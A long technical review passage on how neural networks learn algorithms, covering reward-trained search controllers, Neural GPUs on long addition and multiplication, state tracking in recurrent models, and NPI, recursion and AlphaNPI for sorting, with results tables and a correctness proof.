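The first twelve actions are close to a textbook binary search, though two were unnecessary because the controller halved its upper bound in a separate step. After the twelfth, x had to lie between 96 and 112, which were in the second and third registers. Replacing the first register's value with their average would have given 104, the right position to check next. The controller replaced the second register's value instead, which erased its lower bound. It then compared x with 112 again and with 94, which it had already ruled out, and after seven actions it had excluded only one more position. It then stopped halving and counted up from 94, through two more positions that it could have skipped.

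The controller made its mistake when the registers became harder to track. In a correct binary search, the three registers keep exchanging roles, and the controller has to track in its hidden state which one holds the lower bound, which one holds the upper bound, and which one is free. In this example, the controller lost track of its registers before it began to count, though one example can't establish the cause.

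The search still counted as a success under the task's rules. With 32 actions, the formula gives a reward of 9.69. Proper binary search would have compared x with 256, 128, 64, 96, 112, 104 and 100, for 14 actions and a reward of 9.86. It would have been more than twice as fast, but the reward would have been only 0.18 points higher.

Such a small difference in reward gives training only a weak signal. At UREX's temperature of 0.1, the proper search gets about six times as much weight as the other if the network assigns them equal probability. In the addition task, under the same conditions, an answer with one more correct digit gets about 22,000 times as much weight.

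### How few halvings the pass mark requires

Suppose a controller halves the range a fixed number of times and then checks the remaining positions in order. Ignoring the occasional halving step that lands on the target by chance, h halvings take 2h actions, and checking the remaining n/2ʰ positions takes about n/2ʰ more actions on average. The reward formula gives the following figures, which again are not from the 2016 paper.

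| Method | Actions, 512 numbers | Reward | Actions, 1 million numbers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear search | 512 | 5.00 | 1,000,000 | 5.00 |
| One halving | 258 | 7.48 | 500,002 | 7.50 |
| Two halvings | 132 | 8.71 | 250,004 | 8.75 |
| Three halvings | 70 | 9.32 | 125,006 | 9.37 |
| Five halvings | 26 | 9.75 | 31,260 | 9.84 |
| Binary search | at most 19 | at least 9.81 | at most 40 | over 9.99 |

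Three halvings are enough to pass, whatever the length of the list. On a million numbers, this controller would need about 3,000 times as many actions as binary search and still score 9.37. The formula divides the number of steps by the length of the list, so a method whose steps grow in proportion to that length always loses the same fraction of the reward. Such a method could still have passed if the pass mark had been 9.5, because four halvings score over 9.6 in both columns.

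The networks in the experiment therefore found the correct position of x without using the intended procedure. Their answers on longer lists would still be correct if they had time to finish, but as Nachum and colleagues point out, their running time would approach that of linear search. Judged only by reward, four out of five would have counted as successes. Only a trace of the individual actions showed that the fourth of the five claims, about the intended procedure and its running time, was false for all of them.

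In later work, *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) subtracted a constant amount from the reward for every step, whatever the size of the problem. The 18 extra actions in the example would then lower the reward by the same amount on any list, whereas under the 2016 formula they lower it by 0.18 points on 512 numbers and 0.00009 on a million. The 2020 paper's learned search beat comparable hand-written programs at finding items in ordered lists, though other changes they made could account for this. Their controller imitated a teacher's actions as well as learning from reward, because learning from reward alone was difficult. It also had no recurrent memory, and anything it needed to remember was kept in the environment, where errors could not build up over a long run.

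Another remedy is to reward each question for what it rules out. In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a small language model to find a secret number between 1 and 100 by asking about its properties, such as whether it is even or lies in a certain range. The main part of the reward, given after every question, was the fraction of the remaining candidates that the answer eliminated. A question that halves the candidates earns 0.5 whether 100 are left or four. In the 2016 task, on a list of 512 numbers, the first halving is worth about 2.5 points and the sixth about 0.06, so the incentive to keep halving is small by the point where the controller in the example stopped. When Nath and colleagues trained the same model with a single score for the whole game, it learned more slowly and asked more questions that eliminated nothing. The 2016 environment could also have given this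 kind of reward, since it could track which positions were left after each comparison, but the controller would still have had to keep track of its three registers.

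## Supervised recurrent networks that add long numbers, and the inputs that defeat them

Nobody has tested the five reward-trained adders on long carries. In 2016, Price and colleagues ran this test on Neural GPUs trained with supervision, and nearly all of them failed. Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever had introduced the Neural GPU a year earlier in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, and it had added 2,000-bit numbers without an observed error.

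### A grid that updates all its cells at once

The LSTM in the reward experiments read one digit per step. A Neural GPU starts with the whole problem in its memory, a grid four cells wide with one row for each input symbol. Each cell holds 24 numbers. The symbols go into the first column of the grid, and all other cells start at zero. The network then updates every cell at the same time:

s_new = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B),

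u = σ(U′ ∗ s + B′), r = σ(U″ ∗ s + B″).

The symbol s is the whole grid, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and σ maps any value to between 0 and 1. The star stands for a convolution, which computes each cell's result from the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, using the same weights everywhere. The gate u sets how much of a cell's old content stays, and r sets how much of it is used to calculate the new content. This is the GRU's update with convolutions in place of matrix products and no input after the start.

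Two units of this kind, each with its own weights, alternate. An input of n symbols gets n rounds, or 2n updates, after which the network reads the answer from the first column. The amount of computation therefore grows as n², which matters for multiplication because the schoolbook method needs about d² digit products for two d-digit numbers. The network can process inputs of any length with the same 30,000 or so weights, because all cells and rounds share them.

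Kaiser and Sutskever wrote the two d-bit numbers one after the other, lowest bit first, with a plus sign between them. The two bits of a column are then d + 1 cells apart, so the network has to bring them together before it can add them.

### The best of 729 runs

The training data contained 10,000 random examples of each length up to 20 bits. Training followed a curriculum, moving on to longer numbers once the network got more than about 90% of the answers completely right. Kaiser and Sutskever also set a small share of the values to zero at random (dropout), added noise to the weight updates, and began with six sets of weights, which they gradually forced to become identical. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) lists six such techniques and contrasts them with its own much simpler training.

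For each task they trained 729 networks with different settings and reported the best. The comparison included a recurrent network with a stack as its memory and an LSTM with attention, which can look back at any part of the input while writing the answer. The percentages are the share of answers with every bit correct.

| Task | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
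| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

The LSTM had over six times as many weights as the Neural GPU and was trained the same way. It learned to add at the trained lengths but lost much of its accuracy at lengths only five bits longer. The stack network also had 729 attempts, though with its own training program.

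Usually only a few of the 729 Neural GPUs worked without error at 2,000 bits, while a significant fraction worked at 200. The reward-trained LSTMs had a better success rate, five of 60, but the grid had already aligned their digits. When Kaiser and Sutskever averaged the outputs of five Neural GPUs, the averaged output almost always generalised perfectly on binary tasks. This suggests that the individual networks made their mistakes in different places.

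Some networks trained on only 100 addition examples of each length, or 2,000 in total, could still add 200-bit numbers. Decimal input caused more trouble: networks with 128 numbers per cell learned the other tasks in decimal, but none learned long multiplication.

### Larger networks and a path through other bases

Price and colleagues wanted to know which features of the Neural GPU made it generalise. Because results depend heavily on the random start, they trained about 15 copies of each version on each of 13 tasks and counted how many had less than 1% error on the training data and on much longer inputs.

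| Version | Training data, 24 numbers per cell | Longer inputs, 24 | Training data, 128 numbers per cell | Longer inputs, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 41% | 99% | 53% |
| Without dropout | 83% | 35% | 100% | 46% |
| One set of weights from the start | 67% | 44% | 77% | 62% |
| With batch normalisation | 85% | 26% | 100% | 24% |

Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, helped networks fit the training data but made them worse on long inputs. Using one set of weights from the start had the opposite effect in the larger network. So how well a network fit short examples was a poor guide to how well it handled longer ones. Larger networks did better on both, but the success rate on longer inputs was still only 53% after going from 128 to 256 numbers per cell.

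Learning decimal multiplication depended on both network size and curriculum. Networks with 512 numbers per cell could fit the training data when trained directly on decimal numbers, but they failed on longer numbers. Training first in base 2, then in base 4 and finally in base 10 worked at all three sizes the team tried, from 128 to 512. The smallest networks struggled when the middle step was base 5, and even the largest struggled without a middle step.

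The team also trained networks on binary expressions mixing all four arithmetic operations. After training on 41-symbol expressions, the networks got at most 30% of 201-symbol expressions completely right. This is far from exact, but a mistake in any one operation usually makes the whole answer wrong.

### Two times two, with 99 zeros in front

One network had less than 1% error on random 100-digit decimal multiplications, and it also multiplied 2 by 2 correctly. But when Price and colleagues put 99 zeros in front of each 2, it produced a run of stray digits in the middle of what should have been zeros. In the same format, it got 3 × 5 right but 2 × 1 wrong. One randomly chosen network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they had zeros in front.

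The training data contain short numbers and long numbers with varied digits, but few long rows of zeros, because random digits rarely produce them. The network therefore gets little training in leaving most of its grid empty. Networks trained from different random starts failed on different padded pairs, and averaging several networks removed these errors.

Averaging did not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on them. The typical network failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 columns in binary, or about six in decimal. The team then added long carries to the training data, which consisted of numbers of up to 20 digits. The networks learned to handle carries of length 20, but usually not 30.

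Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder 1,121 times to see whether some random initializations did better. For each network they found the carry length at which it got half the sums wrong.

| Carry length at 50% error | Share of networks |
|---|---|
| 7 to 9 digits | 94% |
| At least 33 digits | about 5% |
| At least 52 digits | 1% |
| Best network | 112 digits |

Almost no networks fell between 9 and 33, which suggests that training led to two kinds of solution. Even the better kind had a limit. The team estimated that it would take 200 million runs to find a network that could carry through 1,000 digits. Extrapolating from the 5% and 1% figures alone gives a few million, so such estimates are rough, but either number of runs would be impractical.

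### Why a parallel update can lose a carry

The typical limits are close to the longest carries in random training data. By a rough calculation that is not in either paper, a decimal version of the 2015 training set would include about five carries that travel at least five further columns, and probably none that travels six. In binary, the longest would travel about 15. Price and colleagues may have trained on more sums, but the longest carry grows only slowly with the amount of data. Random tests miss the flaw because they also rarely contain longer carries.

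Missing examples can't be the whole explanation, because a controller that works column by column can handle a long carry the same way as a short one. A network that updates all columns in parallel can instead have each cell collect information from a fixed number of lower columns and compute from it whether a carry arrives. With a window of eight columns, this rule gets nearly all random sums right.

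In the exact method with local updates, each cell first adds its own two digits, then changes its result if a carry arrives from the next lower column, however late. The Neural GPU has enough updates for this. It makes 4d + 2 updates for two d-digit numbers, while moving the numbers together and passing a carry through all the columns, one cell at a time, takes about 2d. But every cell has to preserve its digits while it waits for a possible carry. If a gate keeps 99% of the content at each update, only about 5% is left after 300 updates. Kaiser and Sutskever had cut off the gates' range so that a gate could reach exactly 0 or 1, which helped slightly.

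The window and the wave could correspond to the two groups among the 1,121 networks. Checking this would require following the carry through the grid update by update, which Price and colleagues did not report doing. They did test the layout of the digits, and found that small Neural GPUs learned binary addition more reliably when the numbers were stacked than when they were side by side. Stacking the numbers made multiplication harder to learn.

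### Hard limits and a rule taught one step at a time

In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) made the Neural GPU simpler and much faster to train. They removed the extra width of the grid and the six sets of weights, and trained on all lengths at once. They also added diagonal gates, which copy a cell's content to its left or right neighbour, so the network can move a number along the grid without rebuilding it at each update.

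Freivalds and Liepins's most important change was to replace the units' usual smooth response curves, which approach their limits without reaching them, with straight lines that stop at the limits. This lets a unit output exactly 0 or 1. Beyond the limits such a unit stops learning, so they added a small penalty for inputs that go too far. Networks with smooth curves fitted the short examples easily but did poorly on long ones.

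The new network reached 99% accuracy on 200-bit binary multiplication after about 800 training steps, compared with 30,000 for the original. Each step took longer, but the whole training took less than 15 minutes. All five networks got at least 99% of the bits right on 200-bit problems. On 2,000-bit problems, all five got more than 90% right, and two got more than 99%.

These percentages count single bits, so an error rate of 1% means about 40 wrong bits in a 4,001-bit output. The best network got all but 19 of 1,024 multiplications of 2,000-bit numbers completely right. Most of the networks also made a few mistakes on short inputs, sometimes on examples from the training data. Freivalds and Liepins therefore said that the networks had not yet truly inferred an algorithm. Their test inputs were random, so the results don't show whether hard limits help with long carries.

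For decimal multiplication, they wrote each digit as four bits, so they didn't need the bases of the earlier curriculum. After training on five-digit numbers, two of five networks multiplied 50-digit numbers with less than 1% error.

Wei (2026) took the idea of exact values further in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, arguing that a network can generalise to any length only if information moves locally, the same rule applies everywhere, and the states return to fixed values after small disturbances. The Neural GPU meets the first two conditions. Wei's network, SEAD, also rounds every cell to one of a few symbols after each update, and it stops when no cell changes.

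SEAD has 99 weights and trained on 16-bit numbers for about 24 seconds. It then added million-bit numbers without error, including the worst case, 111…1 + 1.

| Length | Steps, random sum | Steps, 111…1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,025 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 1,000,001 |

The number of steps shows that the carry moves one column at a time. Each cell reacts only to the few symbols around it, so SEAD meets He and Wu's condition for generalising from finite experience.

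SEAD's training data, however, gave the correct next symbol for single steps of a known rule, so SEAD did not have to discover the wave. Kaiser and Sutskever supplied only the problem and the answer. Wei acknowledges this difference and expects training from complete problems to be more demanding. The experiment shows that a local network can carry over any distance once it has the right rule. But SEAD differs from the Neural GPU in both rounding and training data, so the comparison can't show how much the rounding contributed.

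### A small GRU and different ways to carry

In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025), Cutter Dawes and colleagues gave a recurrent network a much easier format. The network read the two digits of the lowest column, wrote a digit of the answer, and went on to the next column. It had a single GRU layer with as many hidden units as the base has digits. The researchers trained it on all pairs of three-digit numbers in bases 3, 4 and 5.

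They were interested in the carry itself. Carrying a 1 is only one of several consistent rules for writing numbers. In base 3 one can also carry a 2, which gives the counting order 00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21, 10, 12, 11. This is ordinary counting with 1 and 2 swapped. In other systems the carried digit depends on the digits in the column. Two of the three possible carry rules in base 3 always carry the same digit, but only two of the 16 in base 4 and four of the 125 in base 5 do.

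With some of the variable rules, the result for longer numbers depends on how the additions are grouped. One base-4 rule works for two digits, but with three digits it gives 322 for (1 + 2) + 3 and 022 for 1 + (2 + 3). The researchers measured how often each rule gives the same result for both groupings, which predicted the networks' accuracy well.

Averaged over ten runs, the GRU was nearly perfect on six-digit numbers and still highly accurate on ten-digit ones when the carry was always the same digit. It did much worse with most of the variable carries, and the gap widened as the numbers got longer. Accuracy also rose with the base. Going from base 3 to base 5 increases the number of digit pairs from 9 to 25 and the number of training sums from 729 to 15,625, so each pair appears in more training sums.

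The training sums contained every digit combination, so unseen combinations cannot explain the errors on longer numbers. A possible cause is a hidden state that drifts or depends on position.

The comparison between carries is harder to interpret. After reading the first digit of a column in base 5, a network with a single carry digit has to distinguish at most ten cases, while a variable carry can require 25. Five hidden units may be too few to distinguish 25 cases reliably. Testing larger networks would show whether variable carries are still harder to learn when there are enough hidden units.

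### What recurrence contributes

Using the same weights at every step doesn't force a network to do the same thing at every step. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested this with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. An ordinary transformer sends its input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights, while a recurrent one applies the same layers repeatedly. The networks were trained to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps.

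| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, small | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent, larger | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 38.1% | 0% |

Recurrence clearly helped, but even the best recurrent networks were near chance on 40 to 80 swaps. The format of the input mattered at least as much. In the table, each swap is a single symbol and the positions are not labeled. When Jung and colleagues wrote each swap as a short sentence and numbered the positions, the small recurrent network solved every problem at the trained lengths but only 0.3% of those with 11 to 19 swaps. The single symbols had made the task easier, as aligned digits do in addition.

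*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) describes a network that combines neighbouring symbols in pairs instead of working from left to right. It then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one result is left, so a sequence of 1,000 symbols takes ten rounds. This matches a left-to-right calculation only if the way the symbols are grouped doesn't affect the result, and the network's design favours operations for which this is true.

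In addition, each column creates a carry, blocks it or passes it on, and any block of neighbouring columns does one of the same three things. Fast adders in computer hardware use this property to avoid waiting for a carry to pass through every column. A network that had learned how two blocks combine could work out a carry across 1,000 columns in ten rounds, whereas passing it from one column to the next takes 1,000 steps.

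Pert and colleagues tested their network on 21 other tasks that a finite automaton can solve. They trained on lengths up to 40 and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. Their network averaged 100% on 18 of the tasks, an LSTM on 15, and a simple recurrent network on 10. The simple network was perfect at tracking a position on a ring, while the LSTM reached only 60%. The LSTM's ability to count may have hurt it on that task.

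The three tasks on which the new network fell short involved deeply nested brackets. Some combinations of brackets rarely occur in sequences of up to 40 symbols but are common in sequences of 500. Training on sequences of up to 100 symbols raised accuracy to at least 99.9% on all three tasks. Training on longer random sums would not similarly raise accuracy on sums with long carries.

Recurrent networks can also use memory outside their hidden state. According to *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), LSTMs trained on five-digit demonstrations with a memory tool added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, but generalised little or not at all without it.

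### Solutions that exist but that training misses

An architecture can represent a rule if some choice of weights carries it out exactly, but training may not find those weights. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks show how training can find them from short strings alone. Suppose two strings require the same outputs whatever symbols follow, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other string's hidden state towards that of the first then reduces the error, so van Rossem and Saxe argue that ordinary training tends to merge the two states.

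Many newer recurrent networks compute a new state as

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ),

where A and b depend on the input but not on the old state. Such updates are called affine, and they are popular because a computer can process long sequences with them in parallel. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that they have a weakness even when they can represent the task exactly.

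The proof is short, and addition makes a good example. Let c₀ and c₁ be the hidden states for "carry 0" and "carry 1". A column that passes the carry on must leave both unchanged, so Ac₀ + b = c₀ and Ac₁ + b = c₁. Subtracting the equations gives

A(c₁ − c₀) = c₁ − c₀.

If the hidden state has drifted a tenth of the way from c₀ to c₁, it will still be a tenth of the way off after this column. The network can't correct the error, and new errors add to it. An update that is nonlinear in the old state can pull the state back towards c₀. Long carries, where nothing resets the state, should therefore be especially hard for affine networks, though Chung and colleagues tested other tasks.

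They trained networks on sequences of up to 60 steps and recorded the greatest length at which accuracy was at least 90%. Two kinds of non-linear network reached 1,000 steps, the longest tested, on parity, counting in cycles of six, and tracking the order of three objects. Most affine networks failed earlier on at least some of these tasks, but several reached 1,000 on parity. The theorem predicts that errors will accumulate, but it doesn't predict how soon they will affect accuracy. The figures come from the best of many settings, so they don't show how reliably training succeeds.

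Other studies found the same gap. In *M²RNN* (2026), a GRU trained on 128 steps tracked the order of three objects with at least 99.5% accuracy up to 512 steps, while an affine network that can represent the task did well only up to 256 steps. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) reports that some affine networks have difficulty learning tasks they can represent. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026), several architectures received the same series of small glimpses of an image, and only non-linear recurrent networks generalised to longer series.

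*The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) separated what a network can represent from what it learns in training by deleting the added term b(xₜ) from an affine network. The network's matrices A, which only reflect and rotate the hidden state, are enough for the tasks, so it can still represent an exact solution without b(xₜ). One task was to follow one of five objects through repeated shuffles. After training on 32 steps, networks with b(xₜ) were perfect at step 32 but at chance (20%) at step 512, while networks without it were perfect at both.

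Howe then set the weights by hand to an exact solution, with b at zero, and continued training. During this training b grew, and accuracy at step 512 fell from 100% to 23%. Howe suggests that b grows because training rewards confident answers, a larger hidden state makes answers more confident, and only b can enlarge the state, since reflections and rotations leave its size unchanged. The extra growth does no harm within 32 steps.

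Setting the term b to zero after training left correct answers on short sequences intact, although Howe had predicted that the networks relied on b for them. In 18 of 20 networks with the smallest sufficient number of reflections, it also restored accuracy at step 512. Those networks had learned the exact rule along with an unnecessary term that masked it. In networks with more reflections than necessary, setting b to zero rarely restored accuracy. On counting in cycles of three, most networks failed at step 512 even without b, and Howe leaves the reason open.

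## Sorting: demonstrations, recursion and search guided by reward

Howe's networks went wrong on long sequences because a small unnecessary term changed the hidden state at every step. Clearing the hidden state often can keep such changes from building up, but this requires a task that divides into short pieces. Sorting divides well, and several research groups used this to train controllers to sort. The earliest group had to show the network every step. A later group needed only a reward for correct results, but still supplied much of the procedure's structure.

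### Subprograms learned from full execution records

In 2015, Zaremba and Sutskever's controller sorted short lists by an ad hoc method that relied on its internal memory. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, instead taught a network a specific procedure, bubble sort. Bubble sort sweeps through the list from left to right, compares each pair of neighbours, and swaps them if the left number is larger. Each sweep moves the largest number not yet in place to its final position, so n sweeps are enough for n numbers. With n sweeps of n − 1 comparisons each, sorting 20 numbers takes 380 comparisons and sorting 60 takes 3,540.

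Reed and de Freitas divided the procedure into named subprograms.

| Subprogram | Task | Main subprograms it calls |
|---|---|---|
| BUBBLESORT | sort the list | BUBBLE, RESET |
| BUBBLE | make one sweep | BSTEP |
| BSTEP | handle one pair and move right | COMPSWAP, RSHIFT |
| COMPSWAP | swap the pair if necessary | none |
| RESET | return both pointers to the start | LSHIFT |

A single LSTM, the core of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), runs all of them. At each step it receives a learned code for the current subprogram, any arguments, and the values under the pointers. It outputs the next subprogram to call, its arguments, and the probability that the current subprogram has finished. If this probability exceeds one half, control returns to the caller. At each new call, the system saves the caller's hidden state on a stack and resets the hidden state to zeros. When the call ends,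 the caller continues from its saved state.

Reed and de Freitas used supervised training on full execution records, which add to a trace every subprogram call and the point where each subprogram ends. They generated 64 records for each list length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in total.

The trained NPI network could sort lists of up to about 60 single-digit numbers. On longer lists its sweeps took the wrong number of steps, which suggested a problem with counting. The interface marked both ends of the list, so the network did not need to count, but like the reversal controllers of 2015, it had apparently not learned to rely on the markers alone. An ordinary LSTM that was trained on the same lists, and that read the whole list and then output it sorted, failed beyond 25 numbers. On lists of 20 numbers, the NPI network was almost perfect after eight records, while the LSTM needed more than 250 examples.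 But one record of a 20-number sort contains hundreds of correct steps, so the NPI network received more information per example.

For addition, the format of the input mattered more than the subprograms. NPI added numbers of up to 3,000 digits, the longest Reed and de Freitas tried. An ordinary LSTM added numbers of just over 2,000 digits when it read the aligned digits from the lowest column and wrote each answer digit immediately. When it had to read all the columns before writing, it could add numbers of only slightly more than five digits.

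Reed and de Freitas also tested whether the network could reuse what it had learned. They trained one network on addition, sorting and rotating images of cars, and then froze all its weights. Next they trained only the codes for two new subprograms. One moves the pointers to the right end of the list, and the other finds the largest number by sorting the list and then calling the first. The network found the maximum every time and did no worse on the old tasks. This is some evidence for the fifth claim, competence beyond the original task, though the new task consisted mostly of calling the sorting program and the network again learned from execution records.

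### Recursion in place of loops

Clearing the hidden state at each call did not protect NPI from long loops. On a list of 60 numbers, BUBBLE calls BSTEP 59 times, and BUBBLE's own hidden state has to last through all of those calls, compared with at most 19 in training.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, removed the loops by changing the execution records but not the network. BSTEP now handles one pair, moves right, and calls itself. The new call starts from a hidden state of zeros and does the same for the next pair. Once the pointer has passed the end of the list, the next call returns immediately. LSHIFT and BUBBLESORT call themselves in the same way. No subprogram takes more than three steps of its own, however long the list is.

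Cai and colleagues trained three networks on the same 100 lists of two numbers. In the partly recursive version, only BUBBLESORT called itself, so the loops inside each sweep remained. They tested each network on 30 random lists of each length.

| Version | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 8 numbers | 90 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With loops | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Partly recursive | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
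| Fully recursive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network with loops was never trained on a sweep with more than one comparison, so its failure on three numbers is unsurprising. The recursive records of the same two-number lists contain the only two calls a longer sweep needs, one that handles a pair and continues and one that reaches the end and stops.

### Why a finite check covers every list

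Recursion also made a proof possible. For bubble sort, the argument has five steps.

1. Every call starts from the same hidden state. What the network does next therefore depends only on the subprogram, its arguments, and what the network has observed since the call began.
2. Each observation consists of four yes-or-no facts: whether the left number is at most as large as the right one, whether each of the two pointers is inside the list, and whether the number of sweeps has reached the length of the list. That allows at most 16 different observations. Since no call takes more than three steps, only finitely many sequences of observations can occur within a call, whatever the length of the list.
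3. Let V be the set of these sequences, M the trained network and P a correct recursive bubble sort. One checks that M(i) = P(i) for every i in V, meaning that the network takes the same next step as the correct program. The network's calculation involves no chance, so one check per sequence is enough.
4. Now take any list. The network and the correct program begin in the same situation and take the same step, which leaves the list and the pointers in the same state. They therefore also take the same second step, and so on until the end.
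5. Bubble sort puts every list in order, so the network does too.

A single list can replace presenting the sequences in V one at a time, provided that sorting it passes through all of them. Cai and colleagues found such a list of ten numbers. Sorting it involves 90 comparisons, and the network handled the entire list correctly.

This result supports the third and fourth of the five claims. The network sorts every list correctly and follows the intended procedure step by step. The result also resolves the worry about drift, because no hidden state has to last longer than the sequences in the check.

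The proof relies on a good deal that the network did not learn:

- The interface compares the two numbers and passes on only the result. In the original version, the network received the digits themselves, which made V much larger. Cai and colleagues therefore verified a separate network with the simpler input. It had trained on three lists, two of seven numbers and one of six.
- The interface also counts the sweeps, marks the ends of the list, and carries out every move and swap without error. The call stack clears and restores the hidden state.
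- The execution records come from people who already had a recursive bubble sort. They name each subprogram and give the correct step in every situation.
- Cai and colleagues had to work out V by reasoning about the correct program. If they had overlooked a possible sequence, the proof would have a gap.

The network's remaining task was to learn which of a few steps to take in each of a few situations, which a small lookup table could also do. The achievement was to show that a trained LSTM had learned this mapping without errors in the situations that matter.

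For addition, the check required testing 20,181 sums, assuming that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros. The version with loops also correctly computed every sum that Cai and colleagues tried, with numbers of up to 5,000 digits, but this method couldn't prove it correct because its hidden state persists through the whole sum. Recursion improved accuracy too when there was very little training data. After training on five single-digit sums, the recursive network could add long numbers made up of the same digit pairs, but the one with loops could not.

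Neural programs can generalise without recursion. Lan and colleagues proved that an adder with no subprograms or recursive calls is correct, although Cai and colleagues had earlier argued that recursion was necessary. The proof for bubble sort needs a hidden state that keeps returning to a known value, and recursion is one way to make it do so. Later proofs also cover controllers that learned without subprogram labels.

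### A reward for each subprogram

Execution records are hard to obtain because producing them requires a working program. Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, replaced them with a reward of 1 if a subprogram finishes correctly and 0 otherwise. An earlier group had tried to train NPI with REINFORCE and failed even on simple recursive programs. Pierrot and colleagues' system, AlphaNPI, combines NPI with the search method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess.

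Before each action, AlphaNPI tries out possible continuations in a simulation of the environment. It runs 200 simulations during training on sorting. At each point in a simulation it picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(Σ N) / (1 + N(a)) + L(a).

Q(a) is the search's current estimate of the reward after action a, P(a) is the probability that the network gives to a, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a. The sum runs over the available actions, and c is a constant. The middle term favours actions that have a high P(a) but that the search has rarely tried. L(a) favours calls to subprograms just below the current one in the hierarchy. After the simulations, AlphaNPI chooses its real action according to how often the search tried each action.

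Training then moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The environment still provides only one bit per attempt, but the search turns it into a target for every step, which eases the problem that made episodic reward so difficult for REINFORCE. To do this, the search must be able to return the environment to an earlier state and try several actions from the same position. The controllers of Nachum and colleagues could not do this.

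Pierrot and colleagues trained the version with loops on lists of two to seven numbers and the recursive version on lists of two to four. They then tested both on 40 random lists of each length, with and without search.

| Version | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 60 numbers | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, with search | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Recursive, with search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
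| Loops, network alone | 85% | 85% | 40% | 10% |
| Recursive, network alone | 70% | 60% | 35% | 10% |

Recursion helped a lot at 100 numbers with search but did not help without it, though the recursive network had also trained on shorter lists. A network that took the correct step in every situation, like the one Cai and colleagues verified, would score 100% at every length. The recursive AlphaNPI network must therefore have learned some wrong steps, perhaps for particular pairs of digits, which a longer list is more likely to contain.

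The search corrects many of these mistakes, and it used only five simulations per action in the tests. However, it receives the actual reward when a simulated attempt stops, so it can check whether a subprogram would succeed before choosing a real action. The results with search therefore measure the network together with a simulator and a set of success tests. They are also estimates from samples, so 40 correct lists out of 40 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

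### What the designers of AlphaNPI supplied

Pierrot and colleagues gave the network some of the structure of bubble sort by specifying six subprograms on three levels. Each subprogram could call only those on lower levels, though in the recursive version it could also call itself. Every subprogram had its own success test, so the network received a reward for a correct sweep or a correct return to the start as well as for a sorted list. Training moved up a level once the network had mastered every subprogram on the levels already open.

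Each subprogram also had preconditions, which removed it from the options when it didn't apply. BUBBLE, for example, was available only when both pointers were at the left end, where RESET was not available. Bubble sort consists of alternating these two, so the preconditions ruled out many wrong orders. The observation included a bit that showed whether the list was sorted, so the network did not have to count sweeps to know when to stop.

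The hierarchy was essential. By the team's estimate, sorting n numbers takes about 5n² basic moves and swaps but only 2n calls to BUBBLE and RESET, which for seven numbers is 245 compared with 14. When the team removed the hierarchy and trained on lists of up to four numbers, the system with search sorted 94% of three-number lists, 42% of four-number lists and 1% of six-number lists.

The team also had to help the search find recursive solutions. The environment shortened the list whenever a recursive call began and restored it afterwards. The search could easily find non-recursive solutions for lists of two to four numbers, so the team subtracted 0.9 from their reward.

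AlphaNPI's clearest success was on a different task, the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one pillar to another, one disk at a time, using a third pillar as a spare and never putting a disk on a smaller one. The recursive solution moves all the disks except the largest to the spare pillar, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. After training on two disks, the network solved the puzzle without any search for up to 12 disks, the most the team tried.

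Pierrot and colleagues also proved that a network will solve this puzzle for any number of disks, provided it solves the two-disk puzzle with one particular sequence of actions, as trained networks often do. The network observes only five bits. If each recursive call succeeds, these bits are the same at every step for three or more disks as they are for two, so the network, which always picks its preferred action, repeats the same eight actions. The result follows by induction. Such a network learned an exact rule from rewards for correct results, in an environment that had already divided the problem into recursive parts. The team gave no such proof for sorting.

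### AlphaDev and programs as output

In NPI and AlphaNPI, the network executes the algorithm and chooses every move during sorting, so any weakness in it can spoil the result. A network can also output a program that then runs without it. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* with AlphaDev, another system based on AlphaZero.

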